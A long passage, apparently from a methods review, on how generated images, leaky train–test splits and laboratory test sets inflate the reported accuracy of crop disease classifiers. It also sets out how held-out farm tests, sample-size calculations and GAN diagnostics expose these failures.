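Generator artefacts can replace details that the classifier needs, even when every class has the same artefacts. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) separated this effect from errors in what the images show. They added random noise to real photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. A parameter γ sets the amount of noise, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). The resulting images look like the originals but carry the generator's artefacts. All classes went through the same process, so the artefacts could not reveal the label.

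They fine-tuned CLIP on these altered photographs for two tasks. One was to identify aircraft models, which can differ in small details such as the number of engines or wheel arrangement. The other was to sort images into ImageNet's broad categories.

Any amount of artefacts lowered accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed until γ reached 0.5. A cat is still recognisable after heavy alteration, but an aircraft can lose the detail that identifies it. From about γ = 0.6, the alteration visibly damaged engines and wheels.

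Artefacts were only part of the problem. Aircraft photographs altered at γ = 0.5 had strong artefacts but kept the right engines, and they were much better training data than images Stable Diffusion generated from text. Even photographs altered beyond γ = 0.6 did better than the generated images, perhaps because they kept the composition of the originals.

Geng and colleagues measured aircraft accuracy with a final classification layer trained on real aircraft photographs. Training on 139,000 images generated from text raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of photographs from Stable Diffusion's training collection raised it to 82.7%. Adding generated images to the photographs from that collection gave worse results than using those photographs alone.

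The experiment does not fully separate artefacts from lost detail, since removing noise also alters fine texture. This distinction may matter little for leaf diseases, because two leaf spots may differ only in the texture or edge of a patch a few pixels wide. On this evidence, artefacts should harm the classification of leaf diseases more than that of broad categories, even in a balanced mixture.

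### Crop mixtures

None of these shortcut and artefact experiments used crop images. They covered stickers, digits, heart scans, animals, aircraft and everyday objects, and most of the generators were diffusion models. Wimmer and colleagues' GAN is the closest to crop practice because it turns one image into another, as CycleGAN does. The experiments therefore don't show whether crop classifiers have learned the shortcut, but the mix of real and generated images in a crop dataset shows whether they could have.

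In the grape study, the balanced training set had 800 photographs of healthy leaves, 150 photographs of diseased leaves and 2,250 generated images of diseased leaves. Labeling every generated image diseased and every photograph healthy would be correct for 3,050 of the 3,200 images, or 95.3%. The source–label correlation is 0.89, the same as in the blight example. If the three CycleGANs left different traces, as Wimmer and colleagues' separate generators did, a classifier could identify the disease on a generated leaf from those traces alone.

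CycleGAN also alters the background, as Cap and colleagues observed, so the classifier may be able to predict the class without using the leaf. LeafGAN's background loss penalizes such changes but does not copy the original pixels, so faint traces of the generator could remain in its backgrounds too.

Three things could weaken the shortcut in such a mixture. Each grape disease still had 50 real photographs, whereas Wimmer and colleagues' generated class had none. Some symptoms, such as the large dark patches of advanced black rot, are easy to learn. Shrinking every image before training may also remove the finest traces of the generator.

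If a grape classifier learned the shortcut, it would tend to call diseased leaves healthy in vineyard photographs, which contain no generator traces. Recall would be low for all three diseases and high for healthy leaves. Class leakage would be more likely to make the classifier confuse one disease with another.

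## How tests hide these failures and how a field test reveals them

These error patterns show up only on real photographs that are unrelated to the training set. Many tests use easier images, and the patterns they hide depend on how those images are related to the training images.

### Generated images in the test set

A researcher may add the generated images first and split the mixture afterwards. A random fifth of the blight mixture described earlier would hold about 180 photographs of healthy leaves, 20 photographs of blighted leaves and 160 generated images of blighted leaves. A classifier that calls every generated image blighted and every photograph healthy would have 89% recall for blight (160/180) but miss all 20 real cases.

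Testing on generated images also hides distribution shift, because the lesions and backgrounds missing from the generated training images are missing from the generated test images too. It hides class leakage because the labels are wrong in the same way in both sets. If 15% of the images generated as disease A show disease B, a classifier that correctly calls them B loses 15 points of measured recall for disease A on the generated images, while one that has learned to call B lesions A loses none.

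### A generator trained before the split

A test set of real photographs can still hide distribution shift if the GAN was trained on those photographs. Suppose a researcher trains a GAN on all 50 photographs of black rot, generates 750 images and only then sets aside ten of the photographs for testing. If the GAN draws equally on all 50, about 150 of its images derive mainly from the test photographs. A GAN that memorises will reproduce the lesions in those photographs with the right label, and a classifier trained on its images will recognise the lesions in the test. The test score therefore rises as the GAN copies more.

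In *How good is my GAN?*, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) kept their validation images out of GAN training and noted that a number of GAN papers had not. With image-to-image translation, this mistake can also lower the score. If a CycleGAN added black rot to a photograph of a healthy leaf for the training set and the original is in the test set, the classifier has been trained on nearly the same picture with a disease label and may misclassify the original.

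A ready-made generator brings the same risk. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, used generated faces to help recognise ten genetic disorders. They kept each patient's photographs on one side of the split, but acknowledge that their checks do not rule out that the generator had trained on the test patients. A large text-to-image model may likewise have trained on any test photograph that was online before its training, including much of PlantDoc.

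### Copies on both sides of the split

Ordinary augmentation before the split causes a similar problem. If a researcher makes four altered copies of each photograph and assigns each of the five versions at random, with an 80% chance of training and 20% of testing, the chance that a test image has no other version in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The test then mostly measures how well the classifier recognises versions of photographs it has already seen, and hides how few kinds of lesion and background the training set contains.

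Public datasets often contain such copies. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited 117,546 plant images already divided into training, validation and test folders. They found 8,672 duplicate pairs. In 3,233 of these, the two images were in different folders, and these pairs comprised 2,876 exact copies and 357 near-copies. They replaced the old division with one that kept related images together.

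Separately named datasets can also share pictures. Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, found 4,062 identical images in both PlantVillage and New Plant Diseases, a collection that contains all of PlantVillage's grape images. A classifier trained on PlantVillage's grape leaves scored 100% on New Plant Diseases. On GVLiD, a set of vineyard photographs with the same four classes, it scored 16.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. To avoid such overlap, *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) removed near-duplicates of PlantVillage images from a separate collection of maize leaves and tested on the remaining 336 images.

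### One set of farms, split at random

Test photographs can differ from the training photographs and still be too similar to them to reveal a model's failures. In *A comparable study*, Suwa, Cap and colleagues (2019) used 963 wide photographs of cucumber plants, each showing many leaves, from several farms, and set aside a random tenth for testing. They also had 51 photographs from different farms. Two standard object detectors, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN, located the leaves and classified each one as healthy or diseased. In other versions, the detector only located the leaves and a separate classifier labeled them.

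| System | Average F1, same farms | Average F1, other farms | Recall for diseased leaves, same farms | Recall for diseased leaves, other farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 alone | 86.0% | 19.5% | 86.9% | 2.3% |
| Faster R-CNN alone | 83.4% | 20.7% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| SSD512 with a classifier trained on 22,196 leaves from the same photographs | 81.9% | 26.4% | 83.7% | 9.9% |
| SSD512 with a classifier trained on 50,000 leaves, many from other photographs | 77.9% | 34.8% | 87.6% | 21.0% |

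Working alone, SSD512 fell from an average F1 of 86.0% on the same farms to 19.5% on the others, and Faster R-CNN fell from 83.4% to 20.7%. Part of the fall came from failing to find leaves at all, as SSD512 located 93% of the leaves on the same farms and 36% on the others. Even so, recall of 2% or 3% for diseased leaves would make either detector useless to a grower, and testing on the random split did not reveal this.

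Suwa and colleagues used no generated images, so the random split hid only the collection gap. It would hide more in a mixture of real and GAN images, because a GAN trained on photographs from those farms would reproduce their backgrounds and lighting. This would appear as an improvement on the random split.

Recent audits have traced the problem to individual sessions, meaning one farm or greenhouse on one day. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, examined a published study of six greenhouse crops that combined photographs with sensor readings. Kang found that 31.5% of the study's test images also appeared in its training set under the same identifiers. Kang then trained a classifier on only the date and time of each photograph. It reached an F1 of 0.91, averaged over the 25 classes, while the study had reported 0.90 for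 its full system. In this dataset, images with the same sensor record nearly always came from one day and showed one disease, so recognising the session was enough to name the disease.

The same thing happens with single plants. After a random split in *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026), 99.9% to 100% of the test images showed a tree that also appeared in the training set. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) split images from field plots randomly by frame, and warns that its scores do not apply to new plants, rows or sessions.

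A random split inflates some scores much more than others. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) measured this on two sets of microscope images. When all cells cut from one parent image stayed on the same side of the split, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.4% in one set, but only from 97.1% to 96.2% in the other. The drop varies, so a researcher can't subtract a standard correction from an inflated score and has to run the test again.

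### A laboratory test set

Even a careful split of PlantVillage tests a model only on laboratory photographs. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each of its 54,305 photographs to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. These pixels show the background, not the disease. Noyan trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the reduced images, and it classified 49.0% of the rest correctly. Random guessing among the 38 classes would be right 2.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest class would be right about 10% of the time. On handwritten digits, where the background gives no clue to the class, the same method scored 11.7%, against 10% for random guessing.

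Noyan blames capture bias, meaning differences in light, camera and photographer's habits that happen to correlate with the class. The split was random, so some of the 49% accuracy may come from training on other photographs of the same leaf or session. Either way, a classifier could score well on PlantVillage without learning much about lesions.

It is less certain whether classifiers trained on whole photographs use the background. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four kinds of network on whole images and tested them on 20 by 20 pixel patches cut from the corners and centre. On a 15-class version of PlantVillage, the networks' accuracy averaged 12.9%, compared with 6.7% for guessing each class equally often. This is weak evidence because PlantVillage's classes differ in size, so a network can beat 6.7% just by favouring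 the largest ones. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, also used 15 classes, and the largest made up 15.5% of their images.

In tests by Molhi and colleagues, one classifier scored 98.97% on whole images, 96.62% on leaves with the background blacked out, and 23.58% on backgrounds with the leaf blacked out. Its average F1 across classes on the backgrounds was 0.26, higher than a classifier could reach by always predicting the largest class. But the masks left the outline of the leaf visible, so some of the background score may reflect the leaf's shape. In the final stage of the classifier's training, two-thirds of the images in each batch also had a removed or randomised background, so an ordinary classifier might depend more on backgrounds.

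Laboratory photographs still differ from field photographs after the background is removed, because light and camera also affect how the leaf looks. Removing the background also has little effect on accuracy for field photographs. Shibuya (2022), in *Evaluation and Investigation of an Automatic Plant Disease Diagnosis System*, tested classifiers for four crops on farms that were not in the training data. Removing the background raised accuracy on cucumber from 61.7% to 63.9% and lowered it on strawberry from 88.3% to 86.5%.

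When a dataset mixes GAN images with real photographs, a laboratory test mainly hides distribution shift. It may also hide a generator shortcut, because capture bias could let the classifier recognise real diseased leaves by their light and background.

Adding some field photographs to a laboratory collection can create a new shortcut. Noyan points out that the extended dataset Ferentinos used in 2018 had only field photographs for 18 of its 58 classes, only laboratory photographs for 28, and both for 12. A classifier could separate many of those classes by whether the photograph was taken in the field or the laboratory, much as it could separate generated diseased leaves from photographed healthy ones.

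### Choosing the best mixture on the test set

Researchers usually try several mixtures, with different generators or different numbers of generated images. Suppose that eight mixtures all have a true recall of 70%. Recall measured on 100 photographs would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best of eight independent results would average about 76.5%. Mixtures tested on the same photographs share many errors, so their best score is inflated less. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the best is still about 4.6 points too high on average. The best mixture would therefore appear to improve on a single run with real images, even if none of the mixtures helped.

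Using the test photographs to decide when to stop training has the same effect. Liao and colleagues saved each network at the point in training where it did best on their 558 test photographs, then reported its accuracy on those same photographs. They acknowledge that the figures are therefore not independent estimates.

A flawed test can also lead to the wrong choice. In the cucumber study, the classifier trained on 50,000 leaves had a lower average F1 on the original farms than the one trained on 22,196 (77.9% against 81.9%), but a higher one on new farms (34.8% against 26.4%). A team that had chosen by the random split would have discarded the classifier that worked better on new farms. A team could reject generated images with unfamiliar backgrounds for the same reason, even if they improved results on new farms.

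### Setting up a held-out field test

In a sound test, the researcher divides the farms into training, validation and test groups before anyone trains a generator. With twelve farms, the groups might have eight, two and two. The researcher uses the validation farms to make all choices between mixtures and settings, and keeps the test farms for the final test. Every photograph from a farm stays in that farm's group, so no plant or leaf appears in more than one group. Ideally, the test photographs also come from a later season than the training photographs. Even then, the researcher leaves older photographs of the test farms out of training, because a vine or fruit tree is the same plant every year.

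*DDD* (2025) shows that this is feasible on a large scale. It used 244,063 leaf photographs from 27 agricultural experiment stations in Japan, with training and test photographs taken at different locations. Staff at the stations had infected the plants, so the labels did not depend on judging symptoms from a picture.

Splitting by farm fails if a disease occurs on too few farms. If the data are split into three groups, each disease has to come from at least three farms. Kang tried splitting by farm on a Korean collection of photographs from 24 farms, and only 72.6% of the test images showed a combination of crop, plant part and condition that also occurred in the training set. Splitting by date covered every combination, but left the same farms in both sets. A researcher who has only one farm for a rare disease can hold out photographs from some dates, but should describe the result as a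 test on new days, not on new farms.

The generator then trains only on photographs from the training farms. The same restriction applies to everything else the generator depends on: the healthy leaves that a CycleGAN translates, any network that cuts out the leaf, and the pictures used to decide when to stop training.

### Screening for near-copies

Even after a careful split, test photographs can leak into the training data through duplicates under different file names or through a pretrained generator. Liao and colleagues screened 1,727 generated faces against their test photographs in three ways. They used exact pixel fingerprints to find identical images, and perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when a picture is resized or compressed, to find altered copies. To find looser resemblances, they measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, the 512 numbers that a face-recognition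 network produces for each picture. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

A similarity of 0.85 means little without a baseline, so the team also measured how closely the real training photographs resembled test photographs, which always showed different patients from the training photographs.

| Nearest match in the other set | Median similarity | Highest similarity |
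|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs and test photographs | 0.670 | 0.898 |
| Generated images and test photographs | 0.591 | 0.851 |

The generated faces resembled the test faces less than photographs of other people did. The team also inspected the closest pairs by eye and found no duplicates.

For leaves, the reference would be the similarity between photographs from the training farms and photographs from the test farms. A generated image that is closer to a test photograph than any real training photograph is should be inspected. The screen should also include mirrored and rotated versions and close crops of the lesions, because a generator can put a copied lesion on a different leaf. The screen can have faults too. Ahmed and Abbas found an error in one of their duplicate detectors, rechecked the 2,031 matches that depended on it and rejected 99.

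### What to compare the mixture with

A high score on new farms doesn't show that the generated images helped. For that, the researcher trains the same classifier on several versions of the training set. With the class sizes from the grape study, they would be:

| Black-rot images in training | What the comparison with the mixture shows |
|---|---|
| 50 photographs | Whether the generated images help at all |
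| 50 photographs and 750 rotated, cropped or brightened copies | Whether the GAN adds anything beyond ordinary augmentation and equal class sizes |
| 50 photographs and 750 more photographs | How much better real photographs would have been |

Researchers use a GAN because they have too few photographs of the rare disease, so they can't make the last comparison on that disease. They can make it on a common disease by hiding 750 of 800 photographs, training the generator on the other 50, and comparing the mixture with the full 800. If even 25 extra photographs of the rare disease are available, researchers can add them instead of the 750 generated images to see which help more. The extra photographs should come from training farms.

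All versions of the network need the same number of training steps, because otherwise some of an apparent gain from generated images could come from longer training. Liao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so the networks with generated images also received more updates.

Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. With three seeds, adding generated faces raised the accuracy of one of Liao and colleagues' networks by an average of 1.02 points, with a standard deviation of 1.49 points. The 95% interval for that gain is about −2.7 to +4.7 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. The seeds changed only the classifier's training, and every run at a given level used the same generated images. A crop researcher should retrain the generator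 as well, because it may collapse in one run and not in another.

Finally, the report should give recall for each class. Generated images raised the overall accuracy of Liao and colleagues' other network from 68.8% to 74.3%, but recall improved for seven disorders and fell for three. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while recall for a rare disease falls, even though rare diseases are usually the reason for generating images.

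### How many test photographs

If a classifier has a true recall of p for a disease and the test has n independent photographs of it, the standard error of the measured recall is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At 70% recall and 100 photographs, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points, which gives a margin of about 9 points either way.

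| Test photographs of the disease | Margin at 70% recall |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many photographs. The formula becomes unreliable for very small classes, which are common. Fifteen of the 120 classes in *CropCop* had fewer than 20 test images, and in a class with four test images, one error changes recall by 25 percentage points.

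Photographs from one farm are not independent, which makes the real margin wider. If each farm supplies m photographs and ρ is the correlation between results on the same farm, the effective number of photographs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 photographs from ten farms and a within-farm correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 100/2.8, or about 36, and the margin of error grows from 9 to 15 points. With 100 photographs from only two farms, the effective sample size would be about 9, too small to conclude much. Two test farms are therefore a bare minimum, and ten photographs from each of ten farms give far more information than 50 from each of two.

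Comparing two classifiers on the same photographs is more precise, because only the photographs on which they disagree matter. Let b be the number that only the mixture gets right and c the number that only the real-image classifier gets right. The difference in recall is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If b is 10, c is 4 and n is 100, the gain is 6 percentage points with a margin of about 7, so the mixture may not have helped. With 400 photographs and the same proportions, the gain would still be 6 points, but the margin would shrink to 3.6. Differences between farms widen these margins.

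### Finding out which failure occurred

A field test shows that a mixture performs badly, but seldom shows why. Two further tests, named by Shmelkov and colleagues, evaluate the generated images on their own. GAN-train measures how accurately a classifier trained only on generated images classifies real photographs. GAN-test does the reverse, training only on real photographs and testing on generated images. Both results need to be compared with the accuracy of the classifier trained on real photographs when it is tested on new real photographs.

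A GAN-train score below the yardstick can mean that the generated images lack variety, look unrealistic or show the wrong class. GAN-test helps distinguish these faults. A low GAN-test score means that many generated images are unrealistic or belong to another class, and a table of which classes the classifier confuses shows whether one disease often appears under another's label. If GAN-test is near the yardstick and GAN-train is low, the images are recognisable but too uniform. A GAN-test score well above the yardstick suggests that the generator has memorised its training photographs. GAN-test isn't sufficient by itself, because a generator that makes one perfect image per class also scores very well.

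Crop researchers can use the GAN-train test, in which a classifier is trained on GAN images and tested on real ones, to measure accuracy first on new photographs from the training farms and then on photographs from the test farms. If the classifier is less accurate on the training farms than one trained on real images, the difference reflects the generator gap between GAN images and real photographs. Any further drop on the test farms mostly reflects the collection gap between photographs from the two sets of farms.

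Shmelkov and colleagues also express the variety of generated images as an equivalent number of real photographs. They train classifiers on smaller and smaller sets of real images until accuracy drops to the GAN-train score. If a classifier trained on 750 generated images of each disease does no better than one trained on 30 photographs of each, the generated images are equivalent to about 30 photographs per disease.

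In 2019, Suman Ravuri and Oriol Vinyals proposed the Classification Accuracy Score, which is essentially GAN-train. They compared a classifier trained on images from a deeper version of BigGAN with one trained on real photographs. The classifier trained on GAN images was about 28 percentage points less accurate on real ImageNet photographs. The scores for individual classes showed which ones the GAN had failed to capture. FID did not predict the overall score.

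To look for generator traces, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that separates real from generated images of the same disease. Using one disease at a time prevents the probe from relying on symptoms that differ between classes. If the new images used for testing are half real and half generated, accuracy near 50% means that the probe found no difference. High accuracy is more likely, but shows only that a shortcut is available. Ahmed and Abbas checked their new split with a similar probe, trained to tell training, validation and test images apart. Its accuracy was 32.8%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Other probes, given only the image borders or only technical metadata, identified the correct class out of 120 for 23.7% and 20.6% of images respectively, although the largest class made up just 4% of the collection.

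To find out whether the crop classifier uses the trace, the researcher tests each class in each source, as Babu and colleagues did with heart scans. These invented results for a grape classifier show why all four groups matter:

| Test images | Correct if the classifier relies on the trace | Correct if the generated lesions are too uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Real, healthy | 95% | 95% |
| Real, black rot | 40% | 40% |
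| Generated, black rot | 98% | 98% |
| Generated, healthy | 15% | 93% |

Only generated healthy leaves can distinguish between the two explanations, and a typical crop mixture has none. CycleGAN can supply them with its second generator, F, which turns diseased leaves into healthy ones. The researcher can make a healthy leaf in a photograph look diseased with G, turn it back with F, and check that no lesion remains. If the classifier labels these leaves diseased, it is probably reacting to the trace. A healthy label is less conclusive, because F may leave a different trace from G.

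### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Many papers offer a saliency map, a coloured overlay of the regions that influenced a prediction, as evidence that the classifier looks at the lesion. The usual method is Grad-CAM. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ from the network's last convolutional layer and weights each one by $\alpha_k$, the average rate at which the score for the chosen class rises with the values in that map:

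$$L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the program enlarges the result to the size of the image. ResNet-50 reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, an area that may be much larger than an early lesion.

Canoski and colleagues show such a map for one vineyard photograph that ResNet-50 correctly classified as downy mildew. The highlighted area lay mainly on the discoloured part of the leaf. They caution that the map is coarser than the symptom and that one example doesn't show how the classifier behaves in general. Measuring what share of the highlighted area falls on the leaf in every test photograph would be more informative.

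Saliency maps can expose a classifier that relies on a hand or a strip of soil, but they are much less useful for detecting reliance on generator traces. A CycleGAN changes an image most where it adds the lesion, so its trace may be strongest there. A map centred on the lesion could therefore come from a classifier that recognises the disease or from one that recognises the generator.

### Matching symptoms to causes

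The table below assumes the researcher has the field test, comparisons and diagnostics described above. Several causes can act together, so a match is a reason to run the check in the last column.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls sharply on new farms, equally with and without generated images | Collection gap | Test on each new farm separately and compare backgrounds, varieties and light |
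| The mixture does worse on new farms than real images only; GAN-train is low and GAN-test normal | Generated images too uniform | Look for missing stages of disease and repeated lesions |
| After mixing, the classifier calls disease B disease A more often; GAN-test labels many generated A images as B | Class leakage | Have an expert label generated images mixed with confirmed photographs |
| The classifier calls real diseased leaves healthy and generated healthy leaves diseased | Generator trace used as a shortcut | Retrain with generated images in every class and repeat the four-group test |
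| GAN-test is low for all classes, with no consistent pair of confused diseases | Unrealistic images or lost detail | Inspect lesion edges and texture at full size |
| The score is far higher than on photographs taken later; some generated images are closer to test photographs than any training photograph is | Test leakage | Trace which photographs the generator and the classifier trained on |
| Images with the leaf removed still score well above the share of the largest class | Background or capture bias | Compare sessions, cameras and backgrounds across classes |
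| The gain disappears with new seeds or new farms | Chance, or selection on the test set | Choose the mixture again on validation farms and test once on fresh ones |

Even a good field test shows accuracy only on photographs like the ones in it. Canoski and colleagues' networks scored between 95.8% and 98.4% on GL-Portugal, a vineyard collection in which most leaves are fully visible, but no higher than 89.7% on GVLiD, a collection of field photographs with more complex scenes. A test built from photographs in which agronomists framed each leaf carefully will overstate accuracy for growers who photograph a whole branch in the wind.

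The test also covers only the diseases on its list. A classifier with four classes must assign a fifth disease to one of them, and recall doesn't measure how confidently it does so. If the same people labelled the training and test photographs and tend to mistake one disease for another, the classifier can learn their mistake and the test will count it as correct.

Recall also does not measure the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common the disease is. If a classifier recognises 90% of blighted leaves and 90% of healthy ones, 90% of its blight alarms are correct in a test with equal numbers of each. In a field where 2% of leaves have blight, the same classifier finds 18 of the 20 blighted leaves in every thousand but raises 98 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

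## What crop disease studies found on real field photographs

Few crop studies have run a held-out field test. Most early gains from GAN images were measured on photographs from the same collection as the training set, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would perform on new farms.

### Early gains on familiar photographs

Nazki, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Image Translation using Adversarial Networks for Improved Plant Disease Recognition*, believed they were the first to improve plant disease recognition with GAN images. They had 2,789 photographs of tomato plants in nine categories of very uneven size. Their AR-GAN adds one loss to CycleGAN. A separate network extracts features from a photograph and its translation, and the loss grows with the difference between these features, which helps preserve the structure of the leaf.

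Balancing the classes with AR-GAN images raised accuracy by 5.2%, compared with 0.8% for ordinary altered copies of the photographs, such as rotated or cropped ones. The comparison is a useful control, but the training and test photographs came from one collection. Cap and colleagues object that such photographs share backgrounds, brightness and camera distance, which they call "latent similarity". AR-GAN may have reproduced that collection better than the altered copies did. Its extra loss may help explain why it mostly failed on Cap and colleagues' photographs with realistic backgrounds, because that loss penalizes every change, including a new lesion.

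*Tomato plant disease detection using transfer learning with C-GAN synthetic images* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2021), the conditional GAN study mentioned at the start, has the same limitation. Abbas, Jain and colleagues conclude that their method improves "network generalizability", but they trained and tested on PlantVillage. *Evaluating video-based synthetic data for training lightweight models in strawberry leaf disease classification* (Miski, 2026) puts their gain over training on photographs alone at 1–4%. Noyan's classifier got 49% of PlantVillage right from eight background pixels, so a gain of that size may not come from better recognition of lesions.

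Leite and colleagues describe a third early gain, from a 2020 grape study by Liu and colleagues. Its GAN has the confusingly similar name Leaf GAN. It trained on 4,062 PlantVillage photographs and produced 8,124 images, and a classifier trained with them reached 98.7%. PlantVillage has 4,062 grape leaf photographs, so the generator appears to have trained on all of them. If the test photographs also came from PlantVillage, information about them leaked into the classifier's training through the generated images.

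### How LeafGAN confines the change to the leaf

Cap and colleagues tested LeafGAN on farms that had supplied no training photographs. They collected photographs of cucumber leaves from several places in Japan between 2015 and 2019. Each shows one leaf near the centre, which is either healthy or has melon yellow spot virus, brown spot or powdery mildew.

The LeafGAN team used 216,000 pictures to build the network that masks the leaf. The mask includes pixels whose Grad-CAM value for "whole leaf" is above 0.35. On 1,000 leaves, the masks reached an F1 of 83.9%. An earlier network by the same team reached 98.1%, but it had to be trained on 8,000 masks.

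The discriminator's loss for the healthy-to-diseased direction is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_y\big[(D(S_y\odot y)-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(S_x\odot G(x))^2\big]$$

Here $S_y\odot y$ is a photographed diseased leaf and $S_x\odot G(x)$ is a translated one, both with the background set to zero. D lowers the loss by returning 1 for photographs and 0 for translations, while G is trained to raise D's output on its translations.

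Suppose a patch of soil has a brightness of 100 and G changes it to 110. The discriminator receives zero for that patch either way, so the change doesn't reduce G's adversarial loss, but it raises the background loss by 10 for every pixel in the patch. LeafGAN gives the background loss the same weight as the cycle-consistency loss.

An inaccurate mask weakens both effects. If it leaves out part of a leaf, the background loss penalizes lesions there. If it includes some soil, G can make that soil look like the soil in the diseased photographs. Cap and colleagues report that the mask fails on overlapping leaves, so they used pictures of single leaves.

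### LeafGAN on other farms

The training set had 12,000 photographs: 4,000 of healthy leaves, 4,000 of leaves with the virus, and 2,000 each of brown spot and powdery mildew. The team trained three LeafGANs and three CycleGANs, one for each disease. Each GAN translated the same 717 healthy photographs, so each mixture gained 2,151 generated images. The classifier was a ResNet-101.

| Test photographs | Number | Photographs only | With CycleGAN images | With LeafGAN images |
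|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original farms, average | 3,042 | 97.2% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Other farms, average of the four classes | 4,389 | 71.3% | 72.0% | 78.7% |
| Other farms, healthy | 1,046 | 85.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Other farms, yellow spot virus | 2,034 | 75.4% | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| Other farms, brown spot | 1,220 | 62.8% | 65.4% | 75.9% |
| Other farms, powdery mildew | 89 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 70.8% |

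LeafGAN's images raised accuracy by 0.7 points on the original farms and by 7.4 points on the other farms. A team that tested only on the original farms would have missed most of the benefit and might have chosen CycleGAN, which did almost as well there. With LeafGAN's images, accuracy was still 19 points lower on the other farms than on the original ones, compared with 26 points lower for the classifier trained only on photographs.

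The classifier trained with LeafGAN images recognised about 160 more leaves with the virus and about 160 more with brown spot. Those gains are too large to be explained by which photographs happened to be in the test, unless results from the same farm are strongly correlated. Cap and colleagues do not state how many farms the test covered, and they give only one result per classifier, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

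The powdery mildew result is weaker. Correct answers rose from 55 to 63 of 89 leaves. If the two classifiers gave different answers for 18 or more leaves, the 95% range for that gain includes zero.

The mildew leaves were also the worst of the generated leaves. The mildew photographs mostly showed early and middle stages of the disease, and many of the leaves were dark blue. Both GANs sometimes copied the colour and added few signs of mildew. If the gain is real, it may have come from something other than better mildew lesions, such as the new backgrounds.

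The 717 healthy photographs were the healthy part of the validation set, which the team also used to measure accuracy on the original farms. The classifiers with generated images had therefore trained on three diseased versions of every healthy leaf in that test, so the 97.7% and 97.9% scores are not independent of the training data. This problem doesn't affect the results from the other farms, which had separate photographs. But the comparison there is still uneven, because the mixtures contained material from 717 photographs that the classifier trained on photographs alone had never seen.

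CycleGAN translated the same 717 photographs and gained only 0.7 points, so neither the extra photographs nor the larger disease classes can explain LeafGAN's gain by themselves. CycleGAN also repainted the backgrounds and sometimes put symptoms outside the leaf, while LeafGAN kept the backgrounds and put symptoms only on the leaf. Either difference could account for the remaining 6.7 points of LeafGAN's gain.

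The team could have separated the two effects by using the masks to paste photographed diseased leaves onto the 717 real backgrounds. If those composites had done as well as LeafGAN's images, the benefit would have come from the backgrounds, not the generated lesions. Composites can work for crops. Leite and colleagues cite a soybean study by Zhang, Wu and Chen (2021) in which a detector trained only on diseased leaves pasted into real fields recognised three diseases in real field images. But when Shibuya removed the background from cucumber photographs, accuracy on new farms rose by only about two points, which suggests that backgrounds are only part of the problem.

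### Does recall by class fit a shortcut?

All 2,151 generated images in the cucumber mixture have a disease label, so a classifier could in principle have used traces left by the generator as a shortcut for predicting disease. In that case, recall on the other farms would have dropped for the disease classes but stayed high for healthy leaves.

The LeafGAN results are the opposite of what the shortcut would produce. With LeafGAN images, recall rose by 8 to 13 points for the three diseases and fell by half a point for healthy leaves, or about five leaves of 1,046. CycleGAN's smaller changes don't fit the shortcut either. Recall rose slightly for two diseases, stayed level for the third and fell slightly for healthy leaves.

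The composition of the training set probably explains this. It contained 8,000 real photographs of diseased leaves, and a classifier that labelled every real photograph healthy would have misclassified all of them. Only 15% of the training images were generated, and the source–label correlation was about 0.27, compared with 0.89 in the grape mixture. Generator traces may still have made the generated images less useful, but relying on those traces would have done little to help the classifier predict the training labels.

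Each LeafGAN trained on at least 2,000 images of diseased leaves, which limits how far the results apply to a team with 50 photographs of a disease. LeafGAN's success is good evidence that image translation can show a well-photographed disease in new surroundings, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for having few photographs of the symptoms.

### The same GAN on tomato

In a 2025 conference paper, *Rethinking GAN-Augmented Data*, Mandalapu, Adedigba and Mallipeddi applied LeafGAN to tomato leaves. They used a public collection of what they describe as field photographs, with 11 classes of 1,000 to 2,100 images each. They trained five networks on the photographs alone, then with 10% and 25% generated images added.

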